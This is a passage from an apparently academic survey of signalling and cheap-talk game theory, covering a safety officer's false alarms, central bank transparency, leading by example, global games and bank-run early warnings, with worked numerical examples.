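The effect of an upgrade also depends on which kind of error the owner removes. If an upgrade eliminates all of the detector's false alarms but the detector still misses one threat in five, an all-clear leaves a 2.2 percent chance of a threat, and the officer still wants people out. She gives orders after 39 percent of all-clears, so four out of five of her orders are still false alarms, even though the detector produces none. Raising the hit rate from 0.8 to 0.854, with as many false alarms from the detector as before, ends the cry-wolf problem completely. The officer cries wolf because she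 worries that the detector has missed a threat, and only reducing missed threats can do much about that.

Rigos and colleagues add that improving accuracy helps little unless occupants know about it. If the owner secretly raised accuracy to 0.85 and occupants went on obeying 58.7 percent of orders, the officer's loss would fall only from 0.057 to 0.054. If the owner told them, it would fall to 0.019.

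### When a better-informed sender hurts the follower

Better detection never hurts the occupant in the table, but it can hurt other followers. In an airport example with the same prior of 0.1, a traveller loses 0.02 by leaving and the authority loses 0.05 when its order is obeyed. With an accuracy of 0.6, the authority doesn't trust an all-clear, so it always empties the terminal and the traveller loses 0.02. With an accuracy of 0.8, it orders her to leave only after a threat signal. Her expected loss rises to 0.025, because she would have preferred to leave after an all-clear too. This harm depends on the rule that she stays unless ordered to leave, since she would otherwise leave on her own.

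In cheap talk, better information can do harm without any such rule. Ivanov (2010), in *Informational control and organizational design*, finds that someone who relies on an expert can gain by making the expert's information less precise, even without learning what that information is. This reverses a result by Dessein (2002), who found that handing the decision to a perfectly informed expert is better than asking for advice, provided the two parties' preferences aren't too far apart.

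In Wolitzky's cheap-talk example, the receiver does better when the sender knows less. The state runs from 0 to 3/4 in steps of 1/4, and the sender wants an action 3/16 above it. If she knows the state exactly, the most she can credibly convey is whether it is 0, and the receiver's average squared error is 1/32. If she can learn only whether the state is in the lower or the upper half, her two estimates are 1/8 and 5/8. A false report would then move the action by 1/2, which is further than she wants, so she tells the truth and the receiver's error falls to 1/64. Letting the fully informed sender decide would give an error of 9/256, slightly worse than the 1/32 from her advice.

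Moscarini (2007), in *Competence Implies Credibility*, reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion for a central bank that announces its intentions. A bank can credibly make finer distinctions when its private signal is more precise relative to its bias towards inflation. The public expects a competent bank to use its discretion mainly to pursue its proper targets.

The two results are compatible if how much the sender can credibly say depends on the distance between her possible estimates. Ivanov's kind of restriction can move the estimates apart, while ordinary noise pulls them together because a sender with a poor signal stays close to her prior. If half of the readings in Wolitzky's example were random, the four estimates would be only 1/8 apart, and the sender couldn't credibly say anything. So a designer who wants to limit what an expert knows should give her coarse categories rather than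 a noisy instrument.

Information can also reach both players before the game begins. Whitmeyer (2020), in *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?*, compares the receiver's best equilibrium before and after public fact-finding. It shows that fact-finding never hurts the receiver if there are two states and the sender's message matters to the receiver only as information. Fact-finding always has a direct benefit, but it can move the players to a belief at which the sender reveals less. Under these conditions, the benefit is always at least as large as the loss. The loss can be larger if there are three states and three responses, or if there are two states and the message affects the receiver's payoff directly.

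Whitmeyer's theorem assumes that the sender knows the state. In the evacuation game, it therefore covers advance news about the panel's reading, which the officer knows for certain, but not advance news about the fire. Suppose the prior is 0.07, at which the officer's orders are sincere, the occupant always complies, and the occupant's loss is 0.062. The fire brigade then starts publishing a daily risk notice, which puts the probability of a threat at 0.05 on half of all days and 0.09 on the other half. On low-risk days, the occupant stays even if the alarm is sincere. On high-risk days, the officer no longer trusts an all-clear and orders an evacuation anyway. The occupant's average loss rises to 0.07, exactly what it would be without a detector, because the notice changes the officer's belief as well as the occupant's.

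### A more expensive order

With the example's other numbers unchanged, the formula for the compliance rate in the cry-wolf equilibrium becomes

r = c ÷ 0.017.

Compliance is therefore proportional to the cost of an order, and it is full once that cost reaches 0.017.

| Cost of an order c | Compliance rate | Officer's loss per 1,000 occasions | Occupant's loss per 1,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
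| 0.005 | 29% | 78.6 | 100 |
| 0.010 | 59% | 57.1 | 100 |
| 0.015 | 88% | 35.7 | 100 |
| 0.020 | 100% | 27.8 | 72 |
| 0.050 | 100% | 35.6 | 72 |

The officer does better when the cost of an order doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. The higher cost hardly matters to her after a threat signal, but it removes her reason to give an order after an all-clear. Occupants know this, so they all obey the orders that follow a threat signal, and the harm from threats falls from 50.4 to 20 per 1,000 occasions. Her total cost of giving orders rises only from 4.2 to 5.2, because she gives 260 orders instead of 422. She would still be better off than at the original cost if each order cost her as much as 0.13.

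Lowering the cost of an order has the opposite effect. If the owner replaced a fire-brigade call-out with a phone alert at half the cost, compliance would fall to 29 percent and the officer's loss would rise to 0.079.

Rigos and colleagues mention this remedy but call it "wasteful" compared with better detection. That is fair, because a better detector makes orders credible and also catches more threats, while the extra cost only makes orders credible. The officer pays that cost on every sincere order, which comes to 2.6 per 1,000 occasions. But both players are still better off than if nothing were done, even if nobody receives the money.

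The owner could charge the officer's department 0.01 per order and pass the money on to the occupants, whose loss would then fall from 0.072 to 0.069. If an auditor can read the panel's log afterwards, the owner could charge only for orders that the panel didn't support. Any charge above about 0.007 would stop unsupported orders, so nobody would pay it, and the officer's loss would be 0.025.

### Drills

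Suppose an order costs 0.02, so the officer gives orders only after threat signals and everyone obeys. Suppose also that each occasion is a day, and that the owner adds unannounced drills on some of the days when the panel shows an all-clear. An occupant can't tell a drill from an unsupported order, so the earlier limit applies, and she has no reason to disobey as long as drills happen on no more than 21.9 percent of all-clear days.

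Beyond this limit, the occupant does better to ignore every alarm. Real orders then achieve nothing, so the officer stops giving them. Only drills remain, and the occupant is right to ignore those. This collapse cannot be predicted from compliance, which stays at 100 percent until the limit, but the drills make the occupant worse off well before then. At the limit, the occupant's loss is back to 0.1, while the officer's has risen by only 0.0005, even if the officer bears the full cost of the drills.

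The limit applies to the mix of alarms. No real building holds drills on a fifth of its days, but in the example the panel also shows a threat on one day in four. The limit allows 162 drills for every 260 real orders, so drills can make up at most 38 percent of all alarms. If its detector and occupants are like those in the example, a building with one real order and two unannounced drills a year is over the limit.

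Rigos and colleagues conclude that it is better to announce drills, because unannounced ones make orders less credible. Their model contains no drills, so the advice rests on treating a drill as an order given after an all-clear. That is reasonable for an occupant who can't tell a drill from a real order. If people know the dates of drills beforehand, even frequent drills don't make an alarm on any other day less credible.

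Announcing drills protects an officer whose orders are already sincere, but it doesn't help one who gives unsupported orders. At the original order cost of 0.01, unannounced drills within the limit don't reduce compliance, because the officer gives correspondingly fewer unsupported orders of her own. If the owner announced the drills, the officer would go back to giving those orders. Letting her label each alarm as she sounds it wouldn't help either, since she would call every alarm real. The announcement has to come from a schedule she doesn't control.

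Drills also have no benefits in the model. Practice might reduce p, the chance of harm despite leaving, but p is already zero in the example. Rigos and colleagues accept that unannounced drills can be useful for collecting data on how people behave. Arguing for announcing every drill would require an estimate of what people learn from surprise drills, which the model can't provide.

### Showing the evidence or watching the officer

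A second panel showing the detector's reading to occupants in the lobby would solve the cry-wolf problem without a better detector or a fee. Occupants would obey an order after a threat signal and ignore one after an all-clear, so the officer would give only sincere orders. The officer and the occupants would both do as well as if a binding rule required sincere orders. This won't work for evidence that has to stay secret, such as details of a bomb threat, or for readings that only a trained person can interpret.

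Watching the officer's actions more closely has different effects, especially if the observer is an employer who wants to judge her ability. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, studies an expert who cares only about seeming able, when neither she nor her employer knows whether she is. In Prat's example, half of all experts are good and the state is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A bad expert's signal is right half the time in either state. A good expert's signal is always right in state 1 but right only half the time in state 0.

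Suppose the expert follows her signal, and the employer sees her action and later learns the state. The employer then assigns these probabilities to her being good:

| | State turns out to be 1 | State turns out to be 0 |
|---|---|---|
| She chose 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| She chose 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Choosing 1 is never worse for her reputation and sometimes better, so she would choose it even after a signal of 0. She therefore can't be following her signal in equilibrium. Her action carries no information, and she is right half the time. If the employer sees only whether she was right, the probability is 3/5 after a success and 2/5 after a failure. She then follows her signal to give herself the best chance of being right, and succeeds 5/8 of the time.

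The result depends on whether one signal is much better news about ability than the other. Let A₁ and A₀ be how much more accurate good experts are than bad ones in each state. If the states are equally likely and signal 1 is the better news, the expert can follow her signal under observation only if

A₀ ÷ A₁ ≥ Pr(signal 1 | state 0) ÷ Pr(signal 1 | state 1).

In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2/3. If good experts recognised state 0 at least three quarters of the time, the condition would hold. Watching the action would then be better than not watching, because it wouldn't distort the expert's choice and would tell the employer more about her.

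Prat also finds that observing actions is safer when results are also observed, because only the fear of failure discourages conformity. This fits Swedish practice, where citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government implements it.

However, judging experts by results can push them towards whichever action is most likely to match the state, as Fox and Van Weelden point out in *Costly transparency*. This is bad for the employer if one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. For example, most threat signals are false, so a safety officer who wanted her record to show as many correct calls as possible would never sound the alarm.

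### Seeing the message or the action

A successor who takes over a job can often choose between reading her predecessor's report and investigating what he did. *Auditing, Disclosure, and Verification in Decentralized Decision Problems* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2016) models this choice. The first decision-maker knows the state θ, chooses an action, and sends a message, which doesn't reduce his payoff. The second decision-maker then chooses her own action. At the start of the game, she can commit to reading only his message. Otherwise she will look at his action, because by then looking doesn't reduce her payoff.

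*Do Actions Speak Louder than Words?* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2014), an earlier draft, gives an example of the case called ideological bias, in which the first decision-maker wants both actions to be θ + b and the second wants both to be θ. A "Carbon Party" sets emissions policy before a "Green Party" takes over. If the Green Party won't look at the Carbon Party's choice, the Carbon Party chooses θ + b. If it will, the Carbon Party has a second reason to choose higher emissions, which is to make its successor think that high emissions are acceptable. By the separating equation, this adds another b, so the Carbon Party chooses θ + 2b.

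The Green Party can then work out θ exactly, but it has to accept a policy that is 2b too high, so its loss is 4b². If it doesn't look, its loss is at most b² plus the variance of θ, even if it learns nothing from the message. It should therefore commit to not looking whenever 3b² exceeds the variance. If the variance is 1, a b of 0.58 is enough. With a large enough bias, both parties prefer this commitment, although political systems seldom make it possible.

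With agency bias, each decision-maker wants a higher action only when it is his or her own, like managers who enjoy company jets while in office and hold shares afterwards. The first manager still wants his own action to be θ + b, but he now wants his successor to choose less than she would like, so he has a reason to make θ look low. The two motives cancel exactly, so he chooses θ, and the successor can learn θ from his action and choose the action she prefers. The result depends on whether the leader's wish to influence the follower adds to his own bias or offsets it.

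The officer's two motives do not reinforce each other in either of these ways, because an alarm is useful to her only for influencing occupants, and hiding it from them would defeat that purpose.

### What a central bank should reveal

A central bank has several kinds of private information, and revealing one changes what the public infers about the others. In *What Kind of Transparency?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2015), the bank knows its inflation target and an operational shock that affects how its policy translates into inflation. The public sees the policy and forms an expectation of inflation. Output rises only if inflation exceeds that expectation, so the bank is tempted to create more inflation than the public expects.

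If people think that a looser policy is a response to a shock, they expect no extra inflation, and the bank can surprise them. If they think the bank has raised its target, their expectations rise with the policy and there is less to gain. In equilibrium, nobody is fooled on average, and inflation exceeds the target by

g × V_s ÷ (V_s + V_o),

where g is the value the bank places on extra output, and V_s and V_o are the variances of the shock and the target. With g and both variances equal to 1, the effects of disclosure are as follows.

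| What the public can see | Inflation above target |
|---|---|
| The policy only | 0.50 |
| The policy and the target | 1.00 |
| The policy and the shock | 0 |
| The policy with added noise (variance 1) | 0.67 |

Transparency about the shock and the policy helps, but transparency about the target does harm. Secrecy about the target is only a substitute for commitment, so a bank that could bind itself to a rule would not need it. If the bank also wants to keep output stable around a level of its own, moderate secrecy can be best.

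Frankel and Kartik (2018), in *What kind of central bank competence?*, then let the bank's own information be noisy. Better information about the target always helps. Better information about the shock lets the bank steer inflation more accurately, but the public also attributes more of the bank's policy to shocks, which strengthens the bank's temptation to surprise the public. For one set of values they use, the part of the bank's loss that depends on this information is 1.00 when the bank knows almost nothing about the shock, 0.91 at the best level of precision, and 1.15 when it knows the shock exactly. Knowing the shock exactly is worse than knowing almost nothing about it only if the bank's bias towards inflation is strong enough.

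In Tamura's *Information Design, Signaling, and Central Bank Transparency* (2018), the bank chooses in advance what to find out and what to publish. Its best policy is to learn only part of what it could and publish all of it. When the public knows everything the bank knows, the bank can't signal anything through its policy, so it has no reason to distort it. The officer would likewise give up her private panel and rely on the automatic "caution" display in the lobby, and she would do as well as under the best binding rule.

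Tamura's bank chooses not to learn everything because it wants people to overestimate the shock when the efficient level of output is high, which brings output closer to that level. It does this by publishing two statistics that each mix several shocks. The result assumes that information is free and that the bank sticks to its plan for collecting it. Frankel and Kartik doubt that a bank could keep itself ignorant, because once the public's beliefs are settled, the bank always gains by knowing more.

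Tamura models the public as a single observer, while Baeriswyl and Cornand (2010) study firms that each have their own information and also learn from the bank's policy. According to Tamura, they compare several cases that differ in what firms can see, and ask how a bank that can commit to a rule should respond to shocks when its response also informs firms. The bank's best response then depends on what else the firms know.

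The benefit of publishing everything also depends on people reading it. Innocenti and Li (2025) model a public with limited attention, so a more precise message reaches fewer people. They find that the bank should inform the public when shocks are small and be deliberately vague when they are large, because vagueness lets it use surprise inflation to limit swings in unemployment.

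## Followers who have information of their own or must coordinate

So far there has been one officer and one occupant, and the occupant has known only the prior and what she could infer from the alarm. Real followers often have information of their own, and they often care what other followers will do.

### Leading by example

A team leader who wants her colleagues to work hard on a project can work hard on it too, unlike the officer, who sounds the alarm but doesn't have to take the stairs herself. In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, Hermalin (1998) asked how such a leader persuades people when they are free to ignore her and she has reasons to mislead them.

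In his model, only the leader knows how much effort is worth to the team. Members share the return but each bears the whole burden of her own effort, so they work too little. Praise from the leader wouldn't convince them, because she would praise any project. Her own hard work is more convincing because it is worthwhile for her only if the project is good. Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp (2008), in *Economists' Perspectives on Leadership*, point out that the result can be more efficient than if everyone knew as much as the leader. The extra effort is useful because the team would otherwise work too little, whereas the river agency's exaggerated barrier was a waste.

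In Hermalin's model, the leader's share of the profits should be small relative to her effort in a small organisation and large relative to her effort in a big one. Bolton and colleagues add that very high pay can undermine the example a chief executive sets, because employees conclude that she is working hard only for the money.

Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, reduce the idea to a game between one leader and one follower. Each has one unit to keep or contribute. Every contribution pays each player m, which is equally likely to be 0, 0.75 or 1.5.

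If both players know that m is 0.75, neither contributes, because a contributor gives up 1 and gets back 0.75. Yet both would have 1.5 if both contributed, instead of 1. Now suppose that only the leader knows m and the follower sees what she does:

1. The follower expects the leader to contribute when m is 0.75 or 1.5. After a contribution, her estimate of m is the average of the two, 1.125, so she contributes as well.
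2. A leader who sees 0.75 gets 1.5 by contributing and 1 by keeping her unit, so she contributes.
3. A leader who sees 0 would get nothing by contributing, so she keeps her unit, and the follower does the same.

This is the only perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and both players contribute exactly when they should. It works because the follower can't tell 0.75 from 1.5. If she could, she would keep her unit at 0.75, and so would the leader.

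In *Leadership and Information*, Komai, Stegeman and Hermalin (2007) build a theory of organisations in which the leader has no special talent, only exclusive access to information. Her action reveals only part of that information, and the group reaches the best possible outcome even though everyone has a reason to free ride. In *Leading the Ignorant*, Komai (2007) argues that it can therefore make sense to keep members uninformed even if informing them would be free, since they need the information to know when defecting would benefit them.

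Komai and Stegeman (2010), in *Leadership based on asymmetric information*, find that followers ignore a leader who fails a credibility condition, and that large organisations are more likely to fail it. Changing the lowest value of m from 0 to 0.2 in the game of Potters and colleagues suggests why. With one follower, a leader who sees 0.2 would get back only 0.4 for her unit by setting a false example, so she doesn't. With nine followers she would get back 2, so she contributes whatever she sees. The followers' estimate of m is then only 0.82, so they are right to keep their units. As with the officer, full obedience tempts the leader to call for effort on poor grounds. Komai and Stegeman suggest appointing several leaders, or one who must give up more to act. A leader who had to give up 2.5 units would no longer set a false example at 0.2.

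### Do people follow because they learn something?

A follower might copy a leader's contribution out of fairness rather than because of what it reveals about m. To separate the two motives, Potters and colleagues ran the game with followers who knew m and followers who didn't. In each case, some followers saw the leader's choice and others did not. The 192 students played 18 rounds with changing partners. Keeping the unit was worth 40 pence, and contributing it gave each player 0, 30 or 60 pence.

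| | m hidden, choice hidden | m hidden, choice visible | m known, choice hidden | m known, choice visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders contributing when m = 0.75 | 15% | 75% | 16% | 27% |
| Followers contributing when m = 0.75 | 29% | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| Contributions per session (efficient number: 148) | 76.75 | 117.25 | 86.50 | 80.75 |

Making the leader's choice visible raised contributions by half when followers didn't know m, but had no significant effect when they did. Followers who didn't know m copied 81 percent of contributions and 92 percent of refusals. A leader who sees that m is 0.75 gains by contributing if this makes the follower at least 33 percentage points more likely to contribute. These followers were 73 points more likely to contribute after the leader contributed than after the leader refused.

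Fairness played some part. When both players knew that m was 0.75, a third of followers contributed after the leader contributed, and none did after the leader refused. That response rate makes a leader exactly indifferent between contributing and keeping their unit, and most leaders kept it.

Players also learned quickly. In the first round, 75 percent of the leaders who saw 0.75 contributed, and 69 percent of followers copied a contribution. Potters and colleagues attribute this to an unusually favourable game, with a single equilibrium that is efficient and pays both players equally. In *Leadership in Teams* (2002), Meidinger and Villeval used a more complicated game without these features and found that leading by example worked more through reciprocity than through signalling. The evidence for keeping followers uninformed is weaker still. Players earned more with m hidden than with m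 known when followers could see the leader's choice, but the difference was far from significant.

### A follower with her own evidence

Suppose now that the occupant can sniff the air before she decides. Kartik and colleagues prove that if Anne and Bob start with different beliefs, Anne expects new evidence to move Bob's belief towards hers on average, and more informative evidence to move it further. Bob likewise expects evidence to move Anne's belief towards his. This always holds when there are two possible states, but with more states the beliefs and the evidence must meet some ordering conditions.

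Suppose an officer has seen an all-clear and so puts the probability of a threat at 0.027, but has led the occupant to believe that the panel showed a threat. The occupant therefore puts the probability at 0.308. If the occupant can also smell for the threat, the officer expects the occupant's estimate to fall, on average, to 0.217 if the occupant's sense of smell is right 80 percent of the time, to 0.139 if it is right 90 percent of the time, and to 0.027 if it is always right.

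A sender therefore gains less by misleading someone who will learn more later. In the model of Kartik and colleagues, the sender can inflate a report at a cost. If she thinks both states are equally likely and the receiver has independent evidence that is right 80 percent of the time, she gains only 64 percent as much from a slight exaggeration as she would if the receiver had no such evidence. All types of sender exaggerate less in the least-cost separating equilibrium as a result. This makes them better off, because the receiver works out their true beliefs either way.

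The same effect occurs when several senders with opposite biases report to one receiver. Each report gives the receiver outside evidence against the other senders' exaggerations. When one sender becomes more honest, the others have less to gain from lying and become more honest too.

These results assume that the sender's payoff rises in proportion to the receiver's belief. Kartik and colleagues show that without this assumption, better outside evidence can lead to more wasteful signalling. The officer's payoff isn't proportional to the occupant's belief, because her response jumps when that belief reaches 0.2. With a nose whose errors are independent of the detector's, the example has the following equilibria with orders.

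| Accuracy of the occupant's nose | All-clears followed by an order | Officer's loss per 1,000 occasions | Occupant's loss per 1,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sense of smell | 22% | 57.1 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 64.1 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 43.4 | 98 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 32.6 | 72 |

The officer gives more unsupported orders when occupants can smell smoke but not reliably. An occupant who smells smoke needs less persuading, so she will follow a less trustworthy order. If her sense of smell has an accuracy of 0.6, she is willing to leave when the order alone would have brought her belief that there is a fire to 0.143. The officer can therefore give unsupported orders after half of all-clears, but occupants who smell nothing then ignore every order. The officer is worse off than if nobody could smell anything.

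If the occupant's sense of smell has an accuracy above 0.692, an occupant who smells smoke would leave even if the alarm carried no information. The officer then always sounds the alarm, and occupants leave only if they smell smoke. When their sense of smell is as accurate as the detector, the occupant's loss falls to 0.072, but it would be 0.056 if the officer sounded the alarm only after threat signals. This outcome depends heavily on the rule that the occupant stays unless ordered to leave, because the alarm now does little more than permit the occupant to go.

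### When followers depend on one another

An occupant who leaves the building escapes the fire whether or not her colleagues leave too. But in a bank run, a revolution or a switch to a new technology, whether one person should join depends on how many others do.

Suppose two people can join a venture that gives each θ if both join. Someone who joins alone gets θ − 1, and staying out gives 0. If both know that θ is 0.3, there are two equilibria, one where both join and one where neither does. Carlsson and van Damme showed in 1993 that a little private uncertainty about θ can remove this ambiguity, and economists call games with such uncertainty global games. Suppose neither player knows θ, all values are equally likely beforehand, and each player gets her own slightly inaccurate estimate.

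1. Someone whose estimate is above 1 joins whatever she expects of the other, and someone whose estimate is below 0 stays out.
2. Someone whose estimate is exactly 1 thinks the other's is as likely to be higher as lower. The other therefore joins at least half the time, and joining is worth at least 1 − 1/2. So people with estimates slightly below 1 join too, and the argument repeats from there.
3. The same argument works upwards from 0, and the two meet at 1/2, where joining is worth 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

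Each player therefore joins if her estimate is above 1/2. This is the only outcome left, but when θ is between 0 and 1/2, both players would gain if both joined, and usually neither does.

A leader can fix this. *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2023) models a leader who knows θ and moves first, and several followers who see her move and then decide simultaneously. Anyone who joins gets θ minus the share of the other players who stay out. The leader and followers want the same thing, and nobody can free ride because those who stay out get nothing.

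The leader never joins when θ is negative, so if she joins, the followers know that θ is positive. If they all follow, everyone gets θ, and the leader is right to join whenever θ is above 0. But they may not all follow. With two followers, one who joins while the other stays out gets θ − 1/2, which may be negative.

Whether the leader's move gets followers to join depends on how precise their own estimates are. A follower with a vague estimate learns a lot from the move, because it rules out all the bad states she was worried about. A follower who already knows that θ is close to 0.2 learns almost nothing from it and still worries that the other follower will stay out. For two followers with normally distributed errors, the model's payoff formula gives a critical standard deviation of about 0.17. Above it, a follower should join whatever her estimate is, even if she expects the other to stay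 out whenever the other has a lower estimate. Kyriazis and Lou show that when the followers' estimates are vague enough, efficient coordination is the only outcome consistent with everyone being rational and knowing that the others are.

If the estimates are more precise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, followers with estimates below about 0.25 may stay out because each expects the other to. A leader who fears this will join only if θ is above about 0.30, although she knows everyone would gain at lower values.

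But this failure is not an equilibrium. If the followers knew that the leader joins only above 0.30, they would know from her joining that θ is at least that high. The most hesitant follower expects the other to stay out at most half the time, which reduces her payoff by at most 0.25, so she would join. An earlier version of the paper, Kyriazis and Lou (2022), *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games*, shows that the efficient outcome is the only equilibrium in which every player uses a cutoff, however precise the followers' estimates are. So well-informed followers prevent efficient coordination only if the players misjudge one another, which seems more likely in a panic or among strangers than in a team that has worked together for years.

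If the leader herself sees θ with some error, her joining no longer proves that θ is positive. A follower with a very low estimate of θ may conclude that the leader has made a mistake, and stay out. Kyriazis and Lou find that there can still be a single outcome, under a condition relating the leader's error to the followers', but that this outcome involves what they call a "mild" inefficiency. They also warn against concluding that followers should always be kept uninformed, because a leader may want to learn from them.

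### Defending against an attack

A central bank defending its currency wants a different outcome from the speculators betting against it. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan showed in 2006 that, in this situation, a defensive policy can bring back the multiple equilibria that private uncertainty had removed. Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, works through a version with explicit formulas.

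The bank knows its own strength θ, and each speculator has an estimate of θ that can be wrong by up to σ in either direction. The bank sets an interest rate r, which each speculator must pay to attack. A speculator who attacks gets 1 if the currency falls. The bank gives up defending the currency if the share of speculators who attack is larger than θ. Raising r above its normal level costs the bank half the square of the increase.

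If speculators drew no conclusions from the rate r, the currency would fall whenever strength θ was below 1 − r. At a normal rate of 0.5, it would fall at any strength below 0.5, and a higher rate would always deter some attackers.

Speculators who do draw conclusions from the rate can work out which banks would raise it. A very weak bank gains too little from a defence to raise the rate, and a very strong one hardly needs to. Only banks in between raise it, all to the same customary level. A bank that was going to give up wouldn't raise the rate, so speculators who see the higher rate know that an attack would fail, and nobody attacks. If the rate stays at 0.5, the bank could be very weak or very strong, and speculators with low estimates of its strength attack.

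Many different levels can be customary. Each supports its own equilibrium, because no bank gains by choosing a smaller increase as long as speculators would treat it as no defence. The table applies Lukyanov's formulas to two of these levels, at a normal rate of 0.5.

| Speculators' largest error σ | Cost of the customary defence | Currency falls if strength is below | Bank raises the rate if strength is between | Stronger banks face some attack up to a strength of |
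|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 and 1.85 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 and 1.70 | 1.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.50 | 0.525 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.50 | 0.55 |

In all four cases the currency survives at strengths far below 0.5, so the bank's ability to signal makes a collapse less likely. A more expensive custom is worse for any bank that has to follow it. Its effect on banks just strong enough to do without a defence depends on what speculators know. If σ is 1, switching from the cheaper custom to the more expensive one reduces the share of speculators who attack a bank with a strength of 1.87 from 4 percent to 1.5 percent. If σ is 0.25, the same switch raises the share who attack a bank with a strength of 0.51 from 3 percent to 8 percent.

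This happens because a costlier custom changes which banks leave the rate alone. More weak banks do so, which makes inaction look worse. When speculators' estimates are imprecise, more strong banks also leave the rate alone, and this second effect is larger if σ is above 0.5. However, these comparisons are between equilibria, and a bank can't choose the custom.

A defence reveals weakness in one sense, because the strongest banks don't mount one. Lukyanov goes further and describes a "signal of fear", where a drastic measure makes the policymaker look vulnerable and invites a bigger attack. He cites a study by Lorentzen of heightened security in authoritarian states. This may well happen, but not in Lukyanov's formal equilibrium, where speculators attack only banks that have left the rate unchanged. A model of the signal of fear would have to include some banks that raise the rate and still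 collapse.

Kyriazis and Lou model a leader and followers who want the same outcome. They take the contrast with their model as evidence that signalling before a coordination game doesn't have to produce many equilibria.

### Warnings that stop a panic

An authority can also try to stop a run by giving people information. Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, find that the timing matters a great deal.

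Their simplest example has two players, who could be creditors of a bank. The bank may be doomed, sound or in between, and an in-between bank fails if either creditor withdraws. A creditor who withdraws at once gets 1. One who never withdraws gets 2 if the bank survives and 0 if it fails. One who waits and then withdraws gets 1, minus a small penalty c if the bank would have failed even without her withdrawal. Let the probabilities be 0.1 for doomed, 0.2 for sound and 0.7 for in between, and let c be 0.1.

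In one equilibrium, both withdraw at once. Each expects the other to run, so staying pays 2 only if the bank is sound. The probability of that is 0.2, so staying is worth 0.4, less than the 1 from withdrawing. Announcing at the start that the bank isn't doomed raises the probability that it is sound to 0.22 and the value of staying to 0.44, so both may still run.

Suppose the authority instead promises an alert a little later if failure has become unavoidable, taking into account any withdrawals so far.

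1. A creditor who waits will follow the alert. If it comes, withdrawing gives her 0.9 and staying gives 0. If she meant to withdraw even without an alert, she would have done better to withdraw at once.
2. So if no alert comes, nobody who waited withdraws, and the bank survives.
3. Waiting is therefore worthwhile even for a creditor who is sure that the other will run. With probability 0.2 the bank is sound and she gets 2, and otherwise she gets 0.9. The average is 1.12, which is more than 1.

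Both creditors wait, and they withdraw only if the bank is doomed. The argument works for any c below the probability that the bank is sound divided by the probability that it isn't, which is 0.25 in this example. It eliminates every other strategy, so it doesn't rely on the creditors choosing the good equilibrium.

The alert works only if the creditors are unsure about the bank's condition. If they knew the bank was not sound, a creditor who expected the other to run would have no reason to wait. If the authority announced beforehand that the bank was not doomed, planning to wait and then run regardless would no longer be a clear mistake, and the first step would fail. Telling people more at the start can therefore stop a good alert from working.

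Basak and Zhou extend the result to a large number of people with private information, provided that the alert comes soon enough for waiting to be nearly harmless. They compare the alert to bank stress tests. American regulators announced one such test on February 10, 2009 and published the results on May 7, and several studies report that it was effective. But three months is a long wait if a bank could fail in the meantime, and an earlier draft, Basak and Zhou (2022), notes that many real warning systems are based only on the bank's finances, not on withdrawals since the announcement. The result also requires that people choose when to act. If creditors have to decide one after another as their loans fall due, a single alert isn't enough, because each has to worry about those who decide later.

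According to the same draft, the alert remains the best policy even if the authority can't commit to it. This makes sense because the authority wants only to prevent a failure and has nothing to gain by lying. Withholding the alert wouldn't save a doomed bank, and a false alert would bring down one that could have survived. The safety officer, however, could gain by lying, because she would like everyone to leave even after an all-clear.

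## Repeated orders and the effect of false alarms

In the cry-wolf equilibrium, four out of five orders are false alarms, but they do not reduce occupants' trust. An occupant who knows the detector's accuracy and the officer's plan expects this rate of false alarms before she hears any. If she and the officer play the same game again the next day, with an independent chance of a threat, she again assigns a probability of 0.2 to a threat after an order, whether or not the last alarm was real.

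Rigos and colleagues describe the cry wolf effect as a fall in compliance after repeated false alarms, but their game is played only once, so it can explain why compliance is low but not why it falls with experience.

A past false alarm could still serve as a cue. The officer and the occupants might share an understanding that everyone ignores the alarm for a month after a false one. Such a convention can hold up because the silent equilibrium is always available, and it would give an officer who cares about the future a reason not to sound the alarm after an all-clear. But the occupants wouldn't have learned anything from it. A false alarm can change a rational occupant's beliefs only if she is unsure of something it bears on, such as how good the detector is or what the officer is trying to achieve.

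### Learning about the detector

Suppose the detector's accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.6, and the occupant thinks the two equally likely. The prior probability of a threat is still 0.10, and the officer gives an order exactly when the detector signals a threat.

1. The better detector leads to an order on 18 percent of occasions and the worse one on 42 percent, so the occupant expects an order with probability 0.30. An order coincides with a threat with probability 0.075. Her belief after the first order is 0.075 ÷ 0.30 = 0.25, which is above her threshold of 0.2, so she leaves.
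2. There turns out to be no fire. The better detector produces a false alarm with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the worse one with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Her belief that the building has the better detector falls from 0.5 to 0.09 ÷ 0.45 = 0.2.
3. After the next order, her belief in a threat is 0.066 ÷ 0.372 = 0.177. This is below 0.2, so she stays.

The table shows how each possible experience would affect her.

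| First occasion | Belief that the detector is the better one | Belief in a threat after the next order |
|---|---|---|
| No experience yet | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Order, no threat | 0.20 | 0.177 |
| Order, threat | 0.60 | 0.283 |
| No order, no threat | 0.60 | 0.283 |
| No order, threat | 0.20 | 0.177 |

Each correct reading multiplies the odds that the detector is the better one by 1.5, and each error divides them by 4. The occupant obeys as long as she thinks the probability that she has the better detector is above 0.31, so after one false alarm, she obeys again once two quiet occasions have passed without a threat. If she keeps a full count, she will eventually learn which detector the building has, so any loss of compliance is temporary if it is the better one and justified if it is the worse one.

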